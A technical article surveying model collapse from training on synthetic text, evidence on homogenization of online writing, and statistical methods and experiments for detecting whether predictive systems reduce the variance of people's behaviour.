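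In practice, a small share of real text did better than this bound suggests. Wang and colleagues retrained a 125-million-parameter language model for 50 rounds. The variety of its word sequences fell almost to zero with no real text, but with 10 percent fresh real text it stayed close to that of a model trained only on real text, and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen Wikipedia text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise derives a threshold for the weight on newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur.

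Human text was less protective in an experiment with several models. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) ran eight open models for five generations. In each generation, the models wrote into a shared pool, and each was then retrained on the pool from its original weights. When the models contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. When human text filled half the pool, the models drifted in the same direction as in an otherwise similar run without it, but about 1.7 generations behind.

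None of these models began repeating itself in those five generations, and their text became harder for GPT-2, an older language model, to predict with each generation. The spread between the eight models fell by about four fifths when measured with one text encoder, but showed no lasting fall with another. A retraining loop can therefore move text far from human writing without making it easier to predict.

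Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models and found that a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style text written by a model eventually helped when it made up one third of the mixture, but at two thirds it did worse than ordinary web text. These models went through only one round of training on synthetic data, so the results can't show whether the gains would last over several generations.

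The open web still contains far more human text than the 10 percent in the small experiments. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones, so a developer's choice of sites affects how much model-written text a training set contains.

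### Has published writing become more alike?

Wang and colleagues guarantee that a model approaches the distribution of the incoming real data, whatever that distribution is. If people start writing like the models, training on human text will preserve only the variety that text still has.

Early evidence suggested that the data was narrowing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the variance of linguistic complexity in online writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that higher use of language models predicted further falls. This evidence depends on timing, so other changes in what people posted could account for part of the drop.

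Some other reports of growing similarity turned out to be measurement errors. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and average the similarity between pairs. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu, in which conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum seemed to have become more alike after ChatGPT's release, compared with liberals' comments on another forum. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in content, and still got 81 percent of the effect. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, which the measure registered as a change in similarity. Once Liu and Shu corrected for length, the difference between the groups disappeared. The two groups had grown more alike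 between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT came out.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar measure to websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35 percent of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Average similarity in meaning was 33 percent higher among those sites than among the others, and it tended to rise in months with more AI text. Similarity in writing style had no statistically significant link to AI text. The similarity scores were between 0.05 and 0.07, far below the 0.92 for random comments in Liu's Reddit study, so text length probably distorted them less. The monthly correlation is still weak evidence that AI text made sites more similar, since many other things about the web changed over those three years.

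In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern among programmers who entered contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, from 2019 to mid-2026. Their code became more alike in its literal wording, and more of them seeded their random-number generators with 42, a long-standing programmers' joke. Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged.

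Professional prose has changed less than the early evidence might suggest. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had become more varied, while variation in sentence length had barely changed. Shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common in 2021–2025 than in the previous decade, though the later period began before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that language models had little overall effect on the variety of scientific vocabulary across several disciplines. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that English news writing had stayed stable on every measure of diversity, even though newer language models wrote less varied text than older ones.

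The conference study suggests that this gap between what models write and what people publish exists because researchers adopt the tools unevenly and edit the output. That protection against narrowing would weaken if more researchers published a model's text unedited.

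## Measuring whether variance has fallen

People can become more alike while each of them becomes harder to forecast. Whoever monitors the system therefore has to decide whether differences between people or the unpredictability of each person matters before testing whether variety has fallen.

### Choosing a measure

Outcome variance and residual variance need separate records. In the biased-coin example, each group became more uniform while outcome variance stayed at 0.25.

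Outcome variance also combines two kinds of difference. In data on daily viewing, some of the variance exists because each person watches more on some days than on others, and the rest because people differ in how much they usually watch. A forecaster that uses each person's usual amount already accounts for the differences between people. If people become more alike in how much they usually watch, outcome variance falls but the forecaster's error stays the same. The error falls when each person's viewing becomes more regular from day to day, even if people still differ from each other as much as ever.

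Variance suits quantities such as minutes. For choices among categories, such as film genres, a monitor can use entropy, the Gini coefficient or average pairwise similarity. If p_k is the share of all choices that go to category k, out of K categories, then

Entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Gini = Σ_i Σ_j |p_i − p_j| / 2K

Entropy is 0 bits when every choice falls in one category and log₂ K bits when all K categories are equally popular. The Gini coefficient rises with concentration, from 0 when all categories have equal shares to almost 1 when every choice falls in one of many categories. Average pairwise similarity compares people instead of categories. A simple version adds up the smaller of two people's shares in each category, then averages this sum over all pairs of people. The average is 1 if everyone divides their choices among the categories in the same way and 0 if no two people choose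 from the same category.

Suppose four viewers choose between news, sport, drama and comedy. At first, two watch only news, one watches only sport and one only drama. A year later, each spends 40 percent of their viewing time on news and 20 percent on each of the other three.

| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each viewer's choices, on average | 0 bits | 1.92 bits |
| Entropy of all choices together | 1.5 bits | 1.92 bits |
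| Gini coefficient of the four genres | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.17 | 1 |

Viewing has become more varied as measured by entropy and the Gini coefficient, yet the four viewers now have identical habits. Anyone who knew them could once predict each viewer's next genre with certainty, but the best guess is now wrong 60 percent of the time.

Entropy and the Gini coefficient can also indicate opposite changes in diversity. Suppose an audience that split its time equally between two films now gives half of it to one film and divides the rest equally among nine others. Entropy rises from 1 to 2.58 bits because more films have an audience, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.4 because the films no longer have equal shares. But if the eight films that nobody watched at first are included in the initial calculation, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A monitor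 should therefore fix the list of categories before looking at the results.

### Comparing two periods

The F test divides the sample variance in one period by the sample variance in another and compares the ratio with the F distribution, which describes how much the ratio varies by chance when both samples are independent, normal and have the same true variance. When the data are not independent and normal, the test often gives false alarms. El-Kotory and Ebrahim (2026), in *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression*, simulated the similar Goldfeld–Quandt test, which compares the residual variance at the two ends of an ordered data set. With constant true variance and a 5 percent threshold, the test gave false alarms about 5 percent of the time when the errors were normal, but 12 to 19 percent of the time when they came from a t distribution with five degrees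 of freedom, which has heavier tails. When a tenth of the normal errors were replaced with ones seven times as spread out, the rate was 48 to 56 percent.

Collecting more data makes this worse. Cahoy (2018), in *A bootstrap test for equality of variances*, gives a formula for how much the logarithm of a sample variance varies by chance. In large samples it comes to

Var(ln s²) ≈ (κ − 1) / n

where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for normal data and 9 for the t distribution above. The F test assumes 3, so on the heavier-tailed data the true standard error is twice the assumed one, and the false-alarm rate approaches 33 percent as the samples grow.

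A feedback loop can create heavy tails by itself. In Veprikov and colleagues' simulations of repeated retraining, errors that were normally distributed at first soon stopped being so, possibly because they had become a mixture of several normal distributions. For example, if half of a service's users follow its forecasts closely enough to cut their error variance by three quarters, and the other half ignore them, the kurtosis of the errors rises from 3 to about 4.1.

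Levene's test is less sensitive to the tails. It replaces each value with its absolute distance from its period's mean, then compares the average distances as in an ordinary test of means. The Brown–Forsythe version uses the median instead of the mean. In normally distributed data with a standard deviation of ten minutes, a 5 percent fall in variance reduces the average distance from 7.98 to 7.78 minutes. In El-Kotory and Ebrahim's simulations, the Brown–Forsythe test gave false alarms 4 to 6 percent of the time with the heavier-tailed errors and 7 to 12 percent with the outliers. It detected real changes in spread 31 to 100 percent of the time in clean data, depending on the sample size, but only 16 to 27 percent of the time with outliers.

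El-Kotory and Ebrahim propose a test that sorts the data by time or another variable, splits them into three parts and fits a regression in each. It drops the largest quarter of the squared errors in each part, then compares the part with the largest remaining spread to the part with the smallest. When the data contained outliers, the test detected a change in variance 31 to 96 percent of the time. Having three parts also helps it detect variance that dips and then recovers, which the Goldfeld–Quandt test usually missed. But when outliers were clustered in the middle part and made up 30 percent of it, the test gave false alarms 46 to 99 percent of the time. A few weeks of faulty logging could therefore make the variance in the following weeks look unusually low.

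None of these tests estimates the size of the fall. For that, a monitor can calculate the log variance ratio, ln(s²_new / s²_old), and put a bootstrap interval around it:

1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from each period's data, of the same size as the original.
2. Calculate the log variance ratio for the two samples.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and keep the middle 95 percent of the results.

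If the whole interval is below zero, the data support a fall in variance. A permutation test subtracts each period's median from its values, shuffles the period labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled ratio is at least as low as the observed one. Shuffling assumes that the two distributions have the same shape, so a change of shape can distort the result even if the variance is unchanged. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling each period separately. If the same people supply many observations, the monitor should keep each person's observations together when resampling or shuffling.

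The choice of test matters most in small samples, for example when each observation is a city or a week. Cahoy found that with five observations per group and a tenfold difference in variance, Levene's test detected the difference 8 percent of the time on average, and a bootstrap test 26 percent of the time. With more than 15 observations per group, the two tests performed about equally well.

### How many observations a small fall requires

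Cahoy's formula also gives a sample size. To detect a variance ratio r with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each period needs about

n = 2(κ − 1)(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

independent observations. For normal data and a 5 percent fall, this is 2 × 2 × 7.85 / 0.00263, or about 12,000. The last column of the table gives the equivalent for the Brown–Forsythe test, assuming that the whole distribution shrinks in proportion.

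| Shape of the data | Kurtosis | 10% fall, variance ratio | 5% fall, variance ratio | 5% fall, Brown–Forsythe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 2,800 | 12,000 | 13,600 |
| Laplace | 6 | 7,100 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| t, five degrees of freedom | 9 | 11,300 | 48,000 | 20,000 |

The Brown–Forsythe test needs slightly more data than the variance ratio if the data are normal, but less than half as much in the last row. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, so the formula gives no finite sample size for the variance ratio.

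Correlated observations raise these numbers further. If each user supplies m observations, and the squared deviations of any two from the same user have a correlation of c, the monitor needs 1 + (m − 1)c times as many observations. Suppose a service records one value a day for 30 days per user, and any two of a user's values have a correlation of 0.4. For normal data, their squared deviations have a correlation of 0.4², or 0.16, so the multiplier is 5.6. Detecting the 5 percent fall then takes about 67,000 observations in each period, from roughly 2,200 users. Following the same users through both periods recovers some of the lost precision, because lasting differences between users partly cancel out.

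Events that affect everyone are a bigger problem. If the squared deviations of any two users on the same day have a correlation of 0.001, perhaps because of the weather or a football match, 10,000 users provide only about as much information as 900 independent observations. With a million users, the figure is still below 1,000. A large platform may therefore need more days of data, since adding users will hardly help.

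Retraining can also link one period to the next, because a repeatedly refitted model carries sampling noise from all its earlier rounds (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Inference under Performativity*). If each fit passes a fifth of its error to the next, this eventually adds about 4 percent to the variance of the estimates. If each fit passes on nine tenths, the variance eventually reaches about five times what it would be if no error carried over.

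### Tests for any kind of change

Drift-detection software often tests for any difference between old and new data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test draws, for each period, the curve showing what share of values lies below each point, and measures the largest vertical gap between the curves. Maximum mean discrepancy works with many variables at once. It uses a similarity score k and calculates

MMD² = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2E[k(old, new)]

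where old and old′ are two separate draws from the old data, and likewise for the new. With a suitable score, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same. A third method trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones and checks it on records that it has not seen. If the periods are equally represented and the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, something has changed.

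These methods also react to data that have spread out or moved to a new average, so an alarm doesn't mean that the data narrowed. A classifier may tell the periods apart only because a new version of the app fills in a field that used to be blank. The methods can also be slow to detect narrowing. In normal data with a standard deviation of ten minutes, a 5 percent fall in variance opens a gap of only 0.006 between the curves that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares. The test's threshold doesn't fall to that level until there are about 96,000 observations per period. A rise of 0.16 minutes in average viewing time would open a gap of the same size.

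After an alarm, a monitor needs a direct measure of spread to tell whether the data narrowed. A classifier can at least help locate the change if the monitor checks which fields the classifier relies on.

### Watching the data continuously

A monitor who tests repeatedly at the 5 percent level will eventually get a false alarm. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent after five tests on accumulating data, 25 percent after 20 and 53 percent after 1,000. The chance rises faster if every test uses fresh data, reaching 93 percent after 52 independent weekly tests.

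Common monitoring tools have this problem. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran seven standard drift detectors with their default settings on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before any drift began. Four raised a false alarm in more than 90 percent of the streams. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a rolling z-test, which it calls the industry default, on two data sets used to evaluate language models. The test raised false alarms in 75 percent of drift-free streams from one data set and 67 percent from the other.

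If the number of reviews is known in advance, the simplest remedy is to divide the error rate equally among them, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. With 52 weekly reviews, each one-sided test must then reach 3.10 standard errors instead of 1.64, which takes about two and a half times as much data per review for the same power.

Anytime-valid methods let a monitor check the data as often as desired and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. In many of them, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

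*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes a bet on a specific alternative to an existing forecast, which could be the same forecast with a narrower spread. Suppose daily viewing in minutes has been normally distributed with a variance of 100, and the monitor bets that the variance is now 85. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the money by the value's probability density under the narrower forecast, divided by its density under the old one. A value at the mean multiplies the money by 1.085, and a value 20 minutes away multiplies it by 0.76. If the variance really is 85, the money reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 480 independent observations. But the money tends to grow only if the true variance is below about 92, so the bet tends to lose if the variance has fallen only to 95. The guarantee against false alarms depends on having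 the right distribution for the old data.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid that assumption by using ranks. They keep a fixed sample of old data and find the share u of that sample that lies below each new observation. To detect a change in spread, they give the observation a score of

|2u − 1| − ½

This quantity is ½ at either extreme and −½ at the median. Its average is about zero if nothing has changed, positive if the data move towards the tails, and negative if they gather in the middle. The ranks are not independent, because every new observation is ranked against the same old sample, so Kuang and Xia derived the exact probability of each next rank to keep the bets fair.

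In their simulations, with 1,000 old observations, this method almost always detected an increase in the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 within 1,000 new ones. A version that tested whether values had generally moved up or down almost never detected it. A 5 percent fall in variance is much harder to detect. Its average score is −0.008, compared with 0.126 for the simulated increase. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the score, so detecting the fall would take about 240 times as many.

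The score can also be negative when variance has not fallen. Kuang and Xia's method almost always raised an alarm when they replaced normal data with Laplace data of the same variance. The Laplace distribution has more values near the centre and at the extremes than the normal distribution, and its average score is −0.07.

The fixed sample also limits what any such method can detect. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate below a set level for every possible distribution, no amount of new data can make up for a small sample of old data. Under their bound, no such test with 1,000 old observations from a normal distribution can detect a 5 percent fall in variance more than about 32 percent of the time. Farran's monitor instead adds each new observation to its comparison set, so the set keeps growing. After a change, however, the new data gradually come to look typical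 and the evidence of the change fades.

When data have a known range, such as minutes in a day, a monitor can track the variance itself. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) gives upper and lower limits on the variance that stay valid however often the monitor checks them. The upper limit is a weighted average of squared distances from a running estimate of the mean, plus a margin for chance. Errors in the running mean can only raise that average, so they cannot make the variance look smaller than it is. If the upper limit drops below the known variance from an earlier period, the monitor can conclude that variance has fallen. But the method assumes that the mean and variance of each observation, given everything before it, stay constant. Weekly cycles and users' habits break this assumption, so a monitor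 would first have to remove such patterns.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes monitoring methods that raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model perform worse, so that harmless changes don't trigger costly interventions. Such a method would not raise an alarm if a system lowered its error by making people more uniform.

### Scoring a frozen model

A monitor can separate learning from easier data by keeping an old model unchanged. The company saves a copy at launch and tests it on launch-period data that it was not trained on. In each later period, it scores the copy on the new data without showing its forecasts to anyone. The frozen model cannot learn, so if its error falls, the data have probably become easier. The change in the live system's error since launch then splits into two parts:

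(frozen error now − frozen error at launch) + (live error now − frozen error now)

Suppose the video service's error was 60 at launch and is now 45, while the frozen model's error on the current data is 52. Easier data then account for 8 points of the 15-point drop, and retraining accounts for the other 7. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives anytime-valid limits for the average difference between two forecasters' scores, so its method could track the contribution from retraining continuously.

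The check can fail when averages move, because the frozen model's error includes its squared bias as well as the residual variance. If the residual variance falls from 60 to 45 while everyone starts watching four minutes more, the error rises slightly, from 60 to 45 + 16 = 61, even though people have become much easier to forecast. If the model was biased from the start, its error can also fall with no change in variance. For example, the model in the section on accuracy scores overforecast viewing by three minutes, so its error would fall if average viewing rose to match its forecasts.

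Subtracting the frozen model's average error for each group of users in each period removes most of this problem. The number of groups should be small, because making enough of these adjustments in effect retrains the frozen model.

If the model forecasts a whole distribution instead of a single number, the monitor can separate the two kinds of change with a histogram. For each outcome, it records the probability that the frozen model gave to a value at or below that outcome, then plots these probabilities. For a well-calibrated model they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Farran notes that a hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, while a slope to one side means they are too high or too low. If residual variance falls from 60 to 45 and the data stay normal, about 56 percent of outcomes fall in the middle half of the frozen model's forecast distributions, instead of 50 percent.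 Farran's own monitor raises an alarm for any change in the histogram, including an improvement, so someone has to look at the shape to tell which change occurred.

Strong feedback can make the frozen-model check misleading. People respond to the live model's forecasts, which may have moved far from the frozen model's since launch. If outcomes now lie close to the live forecasts, with a residual variance of 45, but the average squared gap between the two models' forecasts is 20, the frozen model's error could be 65. Someone monitoring that error would see it rise and might conclude that the data had become harder to predict, when people were following the system more closely. Also measuring the residual variance around the live forecasts and the gap between the two models helps to reveal this.

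### Falls that come from the records

Variance can fall in a company's records even if nobody's behaviour has changed, and the frozen model's error will often fall with it.

Average residual variance can fall because users leave, as with the news site that drives its moderate readers away. Suppose 900 users have a residual variance of 50 and another 100 have one of 150, for an average of 60. If the 100 leave, the average falls to 50 even if the other 900 don't change. The monitor can check for this by comparing only users who were present in both periods.

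A system may also decide which outcomes the company records. Suppose a bank's applicants fall into two equal groups, with default rates of 5 and 30 percent. If the bank lends to everyone, the variance of defaults is 0.144. If it then lends only to the safer group, the variance in its records falls by two thirds, to 0.048, although the applicants are the same as before. To measure the variance among all applicants, the bank would need to lend to at least a small random sample of those it would normally reject.

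Changes in logging can have an even larger effect. Suppose 98 percent of viewing sessions average 30 minutes with a variance of 100, and the other 2 percent run for 120 minutes because the viewer has fallen asleep. The overall variance is about 257. If an update discards these longer sessions, the variance immediately drops to 100. Running the old and new logging side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the fall came from the update. The same problem arises when a language model grades a system's output, since a change in the grader can look like a change in the system. *Who Drifted* uses a separate stream of anchor observations to detect changes in the grader.

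Entropy can also appear to fall because the sample is smaller. A small sample misses some rare categories and exaggerates the popularity of others, so entropy calculated from the observed shares is too low on average. For K categories and n observations, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) in natural-log units, or 1.44 times that in bits. If viewers choose equally often among 1,000 videos, the true entropy is 9.97 bits. The average estimate is 9.89 bits from 10,000 views and about 9.55 from 2,000, though at 2,000 the shortfall is somewhat larger than the formula predicts. A service that began logging a fifth as many views would therefore seem to have a less varied audience. Recalculating the earlier period's entropy from a random sample of 2,000 of its views makes the comparison fairer, because both estimates then have a similar bias.

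## Experiments that show whether the system caused the fall

Variance can fall after a system's launch for many reasons, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate them. An experiment can isolate the system's effect by randomly choosing which people or items the system treats differently. Any later difference between the groups must then come from that treatment or from luck, and a statistical test shows how easily luck alone could produce it.

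Most published methods test for feedback in general, which may widen the spread of outcomes as well as narrow it. To test for narrowing, a monitor usually has to add a group that receives no forecasts and compare its spread of outcomes with that of the group that receives them.

### Adding noise to the forecasts

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, imagine a search engine that classifies results as "newsy" partly because people click on them often. If the engine features newsy results, they get more clicks, and the classifier rates them as even newsier. Engineers who knew about this loop could stop featuring the results in a few searches and see what changed. But in a large company, many models use each other's outputs, and nobody can list every way a forecast might affect its own future inputs.

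For each item, Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between two forecasts:

feedback = ŷ_{t+1}[ŷ_t] − ŷ_{t+1}[∅]

The first term is the forecast the model makes at time t+1 after publishing ŷ_t. The second is the forecast it would have made if it had never published anything. Nobody can observe both for the same item, so the method estimates the effect of publishing from small random changes to what the system publishes:

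1. Calculate today's forecast ŷ_t for each item, and draw a small random number ν for each.
2. Publish ŷ_t + ν, and keep ŷ_t private.
3. In the next period, calculate the new forecast for each item.
4. Regress the new forecasts on the old noise.

The noise comes from a random-number generator, so it is unrelated to trends, seasons or anything else about the items. It can affect the next forecast only if publishing today's forecast changed the data. If the effect is linear, its slope is

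β̂ = Cov(ŷ_{t+1}, ν) / Var(ν)

and the standard error of this estimate is roughly

SD(ŷ_{t+1}) / (SD(ν) × √n)

With 100,000 items, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the next forecasts and noise of 0.1, the standard error is 0.5 / (0.1 × 316), or about 0.016. The method would then detect a slope of 0.044 about 80 percent of the time. The analyst can reduce the standard error by first subtracting the part of the next forecast that today's forecast predicts. If that part accounts for three quarters of the variance, the standard error halves to 0.008.

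Feedback may also be non-linear. For example, another team's software might act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Wager and colleagues therefore extend the method to fit a flexible curve, with jumps at points that the engineers choose in advance.

Their pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine and simulated the feedback. The team was about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and wanted a way to detect any harmful loops. The researchers took about 100,000 records from historical logs and used half to fit the model and half to simulate feedback. They applied about half a dozen rules, each of which raised a feature by a random amount if that feature was already high and the published forecast was above zero. They simulated five periods with noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is enough to move a forecast of 50 percent to about 52.5.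 The method roughly recovered the shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the published forecast. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size in realistic data, but it doesn't show that the live search engine had any.

Adding more noise to forecasts makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published forecasts less accurate. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, simulated a year of weekly forecasts for 100,000 items, using the estimated slope to subtract the feedback from each new forecast. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. With 0.1 the correction was erratic, and with 1.3 the forecasts began badly and never made up for the early errors. The noise also has to stay secret, because a team that could see the original forecasts might use those instead.

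### What the slope leaves out

The same regression can measure the effect on people if the analyst replaces the next forecast with the outcome. But the slope would not show whether people had become more alike. Suppose Y₀ is what a person would do without the system and F is the published forecast, and that the two are independent with the same variance, v. The system might add a fifth of the forecast to the outcome:

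Y = Y₀ + 0.2F, so Var(Y) = v + 0.04v = 1.04v

Or it might move the outcome a fifth of the way towards the forecast:

Y = Y₀ + 0.2(F − Y₀) = 0.8Y₀ + 0.2F, so Var(Y) = 0.64v + 0.04v = 0.68v

In both cases, raising the forecast by one minute raises the outcome by 0.2 minutes, a slope of 0.2. But variance rises by 4 percent in one case and falls by 32 percent in the other.

Useful forecasts are correlated with what people would have done anyway, which widens the difference in variance between adding part of the forecast to the outcome and moving people towards the forecast. In the video example, where the forecasts explained 40 of an outcome variance of 100, adding a fifth of the forecast raises the variance to 117.6, while moving people a fifth of the way towards it lowers the variance to 78.4.

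Outcomes respond to a change in the published number in exactly the same way under both mechanisms, so more data or more noise would not help to distinguish them. The mechanisms differ only when there is no forecast to respond to. The monitor therefore needs to withhold forecasts from a random group, while privately recording what each forecast would have been. If the system pulls people a fifth of the way towards its forecasts, the residual variance among those who see them should be 64 percent of that in the other group. With normal data, detecting this with 80 percent power takes about 160 people per group. Detecting a pull of 2 percent would take about 19,000 per group.

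Showing the control group a neutral number, such as the average forecast, is not a substitute for showing it nothing, because people might move towards that number too and become more alike.

### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a simpler test for yes-or-no predictions that researchers can run before deploying a model. A coin toss decides whether each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1. People act on the prediction as usual, and the researcher compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. This comparison would be misleading with real predictions. If a competent model predicts that certain loan applicants will default, they will default more often than others even if the prediction has no effect. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups alike in everything except the prediction.

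If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, the number of cases that Gower-Winter and Krempl recommend for each group is

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here χ² is the threshold of the chi-squared test, a standard comparison of proportions. It equals 3.841 at the 5 percent level. For rates of 30 and 35 percent, the formula gives 3.841 × 0.8775 / 0.005, or about 674 per group.

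That is fewer than most researchers would want. The formula sets N so that a typical result lands exactly on the threshold. Chance will put the actual result below it about half the time, and the study would then miss a real effect. Replacing 3.841 with 7.85 raises the power to 80 percent and requires about 1,378 per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that can't be distinguished by an experiment with a given budget. If the lower rate is 30 percent and each group has 100 cases, the gap must be about 19 percentage points for 80 percent power. With 10,000 cases per group, 1.8 points is enough. A hospital department that sees a few hundred patients a year could therefore miss all but very large effects.

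They found no data set designed for this purpose, so they adapted one from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had shown some recommended items in random positions. They treated left or right placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Placement affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). Even in the men's data, the correlation between placement and clicks was only 0.004. They detected the effect in 9 percent of random samples of 10,000 and 52 percent of samples of 100,000. Detecting a correlation of 0.004 with 80 percent power takes roughly half a million impressions in total.

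The ZOZOTOWN data have two weaknesses as a test of the method. First, the treatment was a position on a page, not a forecast, so the result shows only that the test can detect the effect of a random treatment. Second, Gower-Winter and Krempl used the women's data to measure the false alarm rate, which never exceeded about 6 percent, but their only evidence that these data contained no effect was that their own test had not found one.

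The test can also miss homogenisation even if the monitor compares real forecasts with no forecasts, rather than with random predictions. In the biased-coin example, forecasts move one group's rate from 70 to 75 percent and the other's from 30 to 25 percent. The overall rate stays at 50 percent, so comparing overall rates would not reveal either change. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can miss effects that vary between cases.

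To adapt this design, the monitor can show the real forecast in a random half of the cases and no forecast in the rest, then compare how often the outcome that the forecast favours occurs in each half. In the coin example, it occurs 70 percent of the time without forecasts and 75 percent with them. The formula, with 7.85 in place of 3.841, gives about 1,250 cases per arm. Keeping the randomly assigned predictions as additional arms would also show what happens when a forecast is wrong.

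### A checkerboard of forced predictions

Feedback can also change which cases arrive. If a bank approves loans for a certain kind of business, more businesses of that kind may apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed their checkerboard method to detect this sort of change in a stream of data. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands. With the default settings, a feature that runs from −1 to 1 has two bands, split at zero.
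2. Predict 1 for every case in one band and 0 for every case in the other, whatever the model would have said.
3. After 1,000 cases, swap the predictions, and keep swapping every 1,000 cases.
4. Within each period, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100, and record how the shares of correct and incorrect predictions changed.
5. After 100,000 cases, use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

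If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases that match them become more common while those predictions are in use. Swapping the predictions between periods helps rule out other causes, because a trend that happens to match the predictions in one period should run counter to them in the next.

There were no real data sets with known feedback of this kind either, so the researchers generated artificial ones. Whenever a prediction matched a target, they changed the chance of drawing similar cases later, and the size of that change set the strength of the feedback. For two of their experiments, the table gives the share of 50 runs in which the method detected feedback.

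| Strength of feedback | Predictions defeat themselves | Predictions fulfil themselves, one class only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Gower-Winter and colleagues set the threshold at 1 percent for each class, but false detections ranged from 0 to 20 percent across all the experiments. They call this result promising. One likely reason for the excess is that the shares of correct and incorrect predictions in a window add up to 100 percent, so whenever one share rises, the other falls. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the two sets of numbers are independent. If they are mirror images, its false-alarm rate at a 1 percent threshold rises to about 7 percent per class. Testing whether the average change in the correct share is zero would avoid this problem.

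The method still worked well when the researchers added sudden changes unrelated to the predictions, unless these came more often than the swaps. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent, since most windows of 100 cases would contain no fraud. It also worked less well when it shared the stream with a normal model. If that model had already moved the data to a stable point, little change was left to detect, so a monitor should run the test early in a system's life. Nobody knows how the artificial feedback strengths in the table compare with those in real systems.

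In the same experiments, a common drift detector that reacts only to rising errors never raised an alarm.

A monitor could test for lost variance by keeping the checkerboard layout but publishing forecasts for one band and withholding them from the other, then swapping the bands each period. It would compare how much the variance in each band changed between the start and end of the period. With 100 periods, windows of 100 cases in each band and independent normal data, this test would detect a fall of about 8 percent per period with 80 percent power. The periods must be long enough for people to respond, and a band's earlier forecasts must not still affect it after the swap.

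### Keeping a group away from the system

A holdout makes the comparison more directly. The company withholds the system from a random group of people for months and compares their outcome variance and residual variance with everyone else's. Both groups experience the same weather, holidays and football matches, so events that affect both equally do not distort the comparison.

The size of the holdout limits how small a difference in variance the company can detect. If 10,000 of a million users are in the holdout and the data are normally distributed, the company can detect a 4 percent difference with 80 percent power. Doubling the total number of users would hardly help unless the holdout also grew.

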